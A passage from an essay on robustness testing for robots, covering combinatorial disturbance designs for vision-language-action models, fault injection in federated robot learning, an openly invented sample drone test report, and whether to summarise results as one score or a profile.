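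A *covering design* reduces the number by testing several pairs in the same run. With four disturbances active at once, each run contains six pairs. Since 231 / 6 = 38.5, the tester needs at least 39 groups of four to bring every pair together, and a design with exactly 39 groups exists. Within each group, nine settings are enough to cover every combination of severities for every pair. For example:

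| Setting | Blocked view | Gripper noise | Late commands | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | Mild | Mild | Mild |
| 2 | Mild | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | Mild | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| 4 | Medium | Mild | Medium | Strong |
| 5 | Medium | Medium | Strong | Mild |
| 6 | Medium | Strong | Mild | Medium |
| 7 | Strong | Mild | Strong | Medium |
| 8 | Strong | Medium | Mild | Strong |
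| 9 | Strong | Strong | Medium | Mild |

Every pair of columns contains each of the nine severity combinations exactly once. The design has 39 × 9 = 351 settings, so testing each 200 times would take 70,200 runs, about a sixth of the original number. Running each of LIBERO-MOR's 40 tasks once per setting instead of five times would reduce the total to 14,040, close to the number the suite already uses.

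Covering designs work best on machines that rarely fail. Engineers use them to test software that normally works, so a single failure points to a bug. Current VLA models fail too often for that. If each disturbance alone leaves 65% of a model's success rate, four with independent effects would leave 0.65⁴, or 18%. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of disturbances make each other worse, so the real figure would probably be lower. Most runs would then fail, and the tester couldn't tell which pair was responsible. A drone that completes about 90% of its flights after a flipped bit is a much better candidate. For VLA models, the tester could use milder disturbances or combine three at a time instead of four.

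Component tests can also help select which pairs of disturbances to test in full simulation. The tester feeds the model stored images, instructions and joint readings with two disturbances added, and measures how much its next movement changes. The tester then runs full simulations of the pairs that had a large effect and a random sample of the others.

This works for only part of LIBERO-MOR. Three of its disturbances alter the commands after they leave the model, and one changes the friction and weight of objects, so a test on stored data can't detect the effects of these four. The 78 of 231 pairs that include at least one of them need full simulation. From the other 153, the tester might choose the 30 with the largest effect and 20 at random. Testing the resulting 128 pairs at medium severity only would take 25,600 runs. Medium is better than strong here because some disturbances at full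 strength already bring success close to zero, so a second one could barely lower it further.

### Faults in robot teams

Robots that work together can spread a fault from one machine to the rest. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *FRL-FI*, studied this in *federated reinforcement learning*, in which each robot learns by trial and error in its own surroundings and shares what it has learned, but not its data. After each training run, the robots send the weights of their networks to a server, which mixes them and sends a new version back to each. For robot i in a team of n, the new weights are

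θ_i(new) = α θ_i + [(1 − α)/(n − 1)] × Σ θ_j, summed over all other robots j

As training continues, α approaches 1/n, so every robot ends up with the plain average.

The study covers simulated drones and a simpler problem in which 12 software agents navigate mazes of 10 by 10 squares. The researchers flipped random bits either in the data the server receives or in the data it sends back. In the mazes, faults in the data sent back did more harm, because with 12 agents and plain averaging, an error in one agent's weight reaches every agent at a twelfth of its size, while an error in the server's result reaches them all in full. A test suite for robot teams therefore has to test the server separately from the robots.

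The timing of the fault also mattered. Early in training, a low bit error rate had no effect because the agents had time to recover. Later faults at higher rates lowered the success rate, though further training eventually restored it to above 96%. Saving backup copies on the server during training and checking for abnormal values afterwards improved resilience by a factor of up to 3.3, with less than 2.7% overhead.

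Wan, Anwar and colleagues also conclude that a team is more resilient than a single agent, but their conclusion is weaker because the team had learned from 12 mazes and the single agent only from its own maze. They suggest that this wider experience explains the difference. Testing a single agent trained on all 12 mazes would show how much of the benefit comes from having teammates.

Averaging gives much less protection against an attacker. A compromised robot can shift the average of 12 weights by 1 if it sends a single value that is wrong by 12. Bagchi and colleagues describe the same weakness in drone teams that agree on a shared value by exchanging messages. Such methods cope well with a lost drone or a broken link, but they assume every drone sends truthful messages, so an attacker who controls one can mislead the whole team.

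In *FRL-FI*, each robot has its own environment, so the robots can't collide or take over each other's work. A complete suite would also need a shared mission, such as six drones delivering 60 parcels. The tester would remove one drone, make another report a false position, and split the team's radio network in two. The tester would then count late parcels and near misses.

### A sample report for a delivery drone

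Results from such a suite could fit on one page. All the figures below are invented.

**Machine and conditions.** The tests use a four-rotor drone with a 15-watt onboard computer. It flies through a simulated suburb in daylight, with wind up to 6 metres per second and no rain. Each condition is tested over 1,000 flights, using the same routes and random seeds. The margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points.

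| Random track | Delivered | Landed safely without delivering | Crashed | Retained success | Energy per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 97.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | – | 211 kJ |
| One flipped bit in the processor | 95.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 98% | 220 kJ |
| Depth noise of 1 metre | 91.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 94% | 264 kJ |
| Commands 200 ms late | 80.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 82% | 325 kJ |
| No satellite position for 30 seconds | 72.0% | 27.0% | 1.0% | 74% | 389 kJ |
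| Depth noise and late commands | 62.0% | 21.0% | 17.0% | 64% | 492 kJ |

| Other results | |
|---|---|
| Targeted track | An attacker can shift the satellite position by up to 5 metres. After 2,000 search flights, the worst case found was a shift during landing, with 44 crashes in 50 repeat flights |
| Recovery from 200 disrupted states | 61% delivered, 30% landed safely, 9% crashed; median recovery time 14 seconds |
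| Held-out disturbances | 70% delivered |
| Longest computing delay | 310 ms |
| Real flights with commands 200 ms late | 22 of 30 delivered (95% confidence interval 56% to 86%) |
| Not tested | Rain, darkness, damaged rotors, other drones |

The energy figure divides the energy used in all flights by the number of parcels delivered. In the combined test of noise and late commands, retained success is 64%, below the 77% expected from the single tests if the two effects multiplied, and crashes rise to 17%.

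### One score or a profile

The makers of this drone might prefer to advertise a single figure, such as its average retained success of 82%. A single score is easy to compare, and if the tester fixes the formula in advance, a manufacturer can't pick out the one row in which its drone happens to win. Long tables also produce false discoveries. If two equally good robots take 22 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, then on average about one test will show a difference.

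But the choice of formula can decide which system ranks first, both in the earlier example of four invented systems and in real results. Li and colleagues sort RoboRecover's disrupted states into nine groups by the stage of the task and what has gone wrong. On the RoboTwin platform, LingBot-VA scores highest (59.5%) when every state counts equally, but Fast-WAM scores highest (55.6%) when every group does. The second formula isn't obviously fairer, because the groups contain between 2 and 44 states, so each state in the smallest group counts 22 times as much as each state in the largest.

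Those averages combine very different results. LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of trials when the arm was in the wrong position while approaching an object, but in only 22% when something was in the wrong position while the arm was placing an object. Fast-WAM recovered in 65% of those placing trials. For someone who needs a robot to stack shelves, that last comparison is more useful than either overall score.

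In the invented drone report, an average based on deliveries would also lead the engineers to focus on the wrong problem. Losing satellite positioning prevents more deliveries than any other single disturbance, but nearly all of those flights end in a safe landing. Late commands prevent fewer deliveries but cause six times as many crashes.

The profile should therefore be the main result. A suite can also publish a ranking if it states the weights next to the score. Fixed limits are more useful for purchase or safety decisions. For example, an operator might accept only drones that crash in fewer than 2% of flights under every listed disturbance. This drone would fail because of its late commands, whatever its average score.
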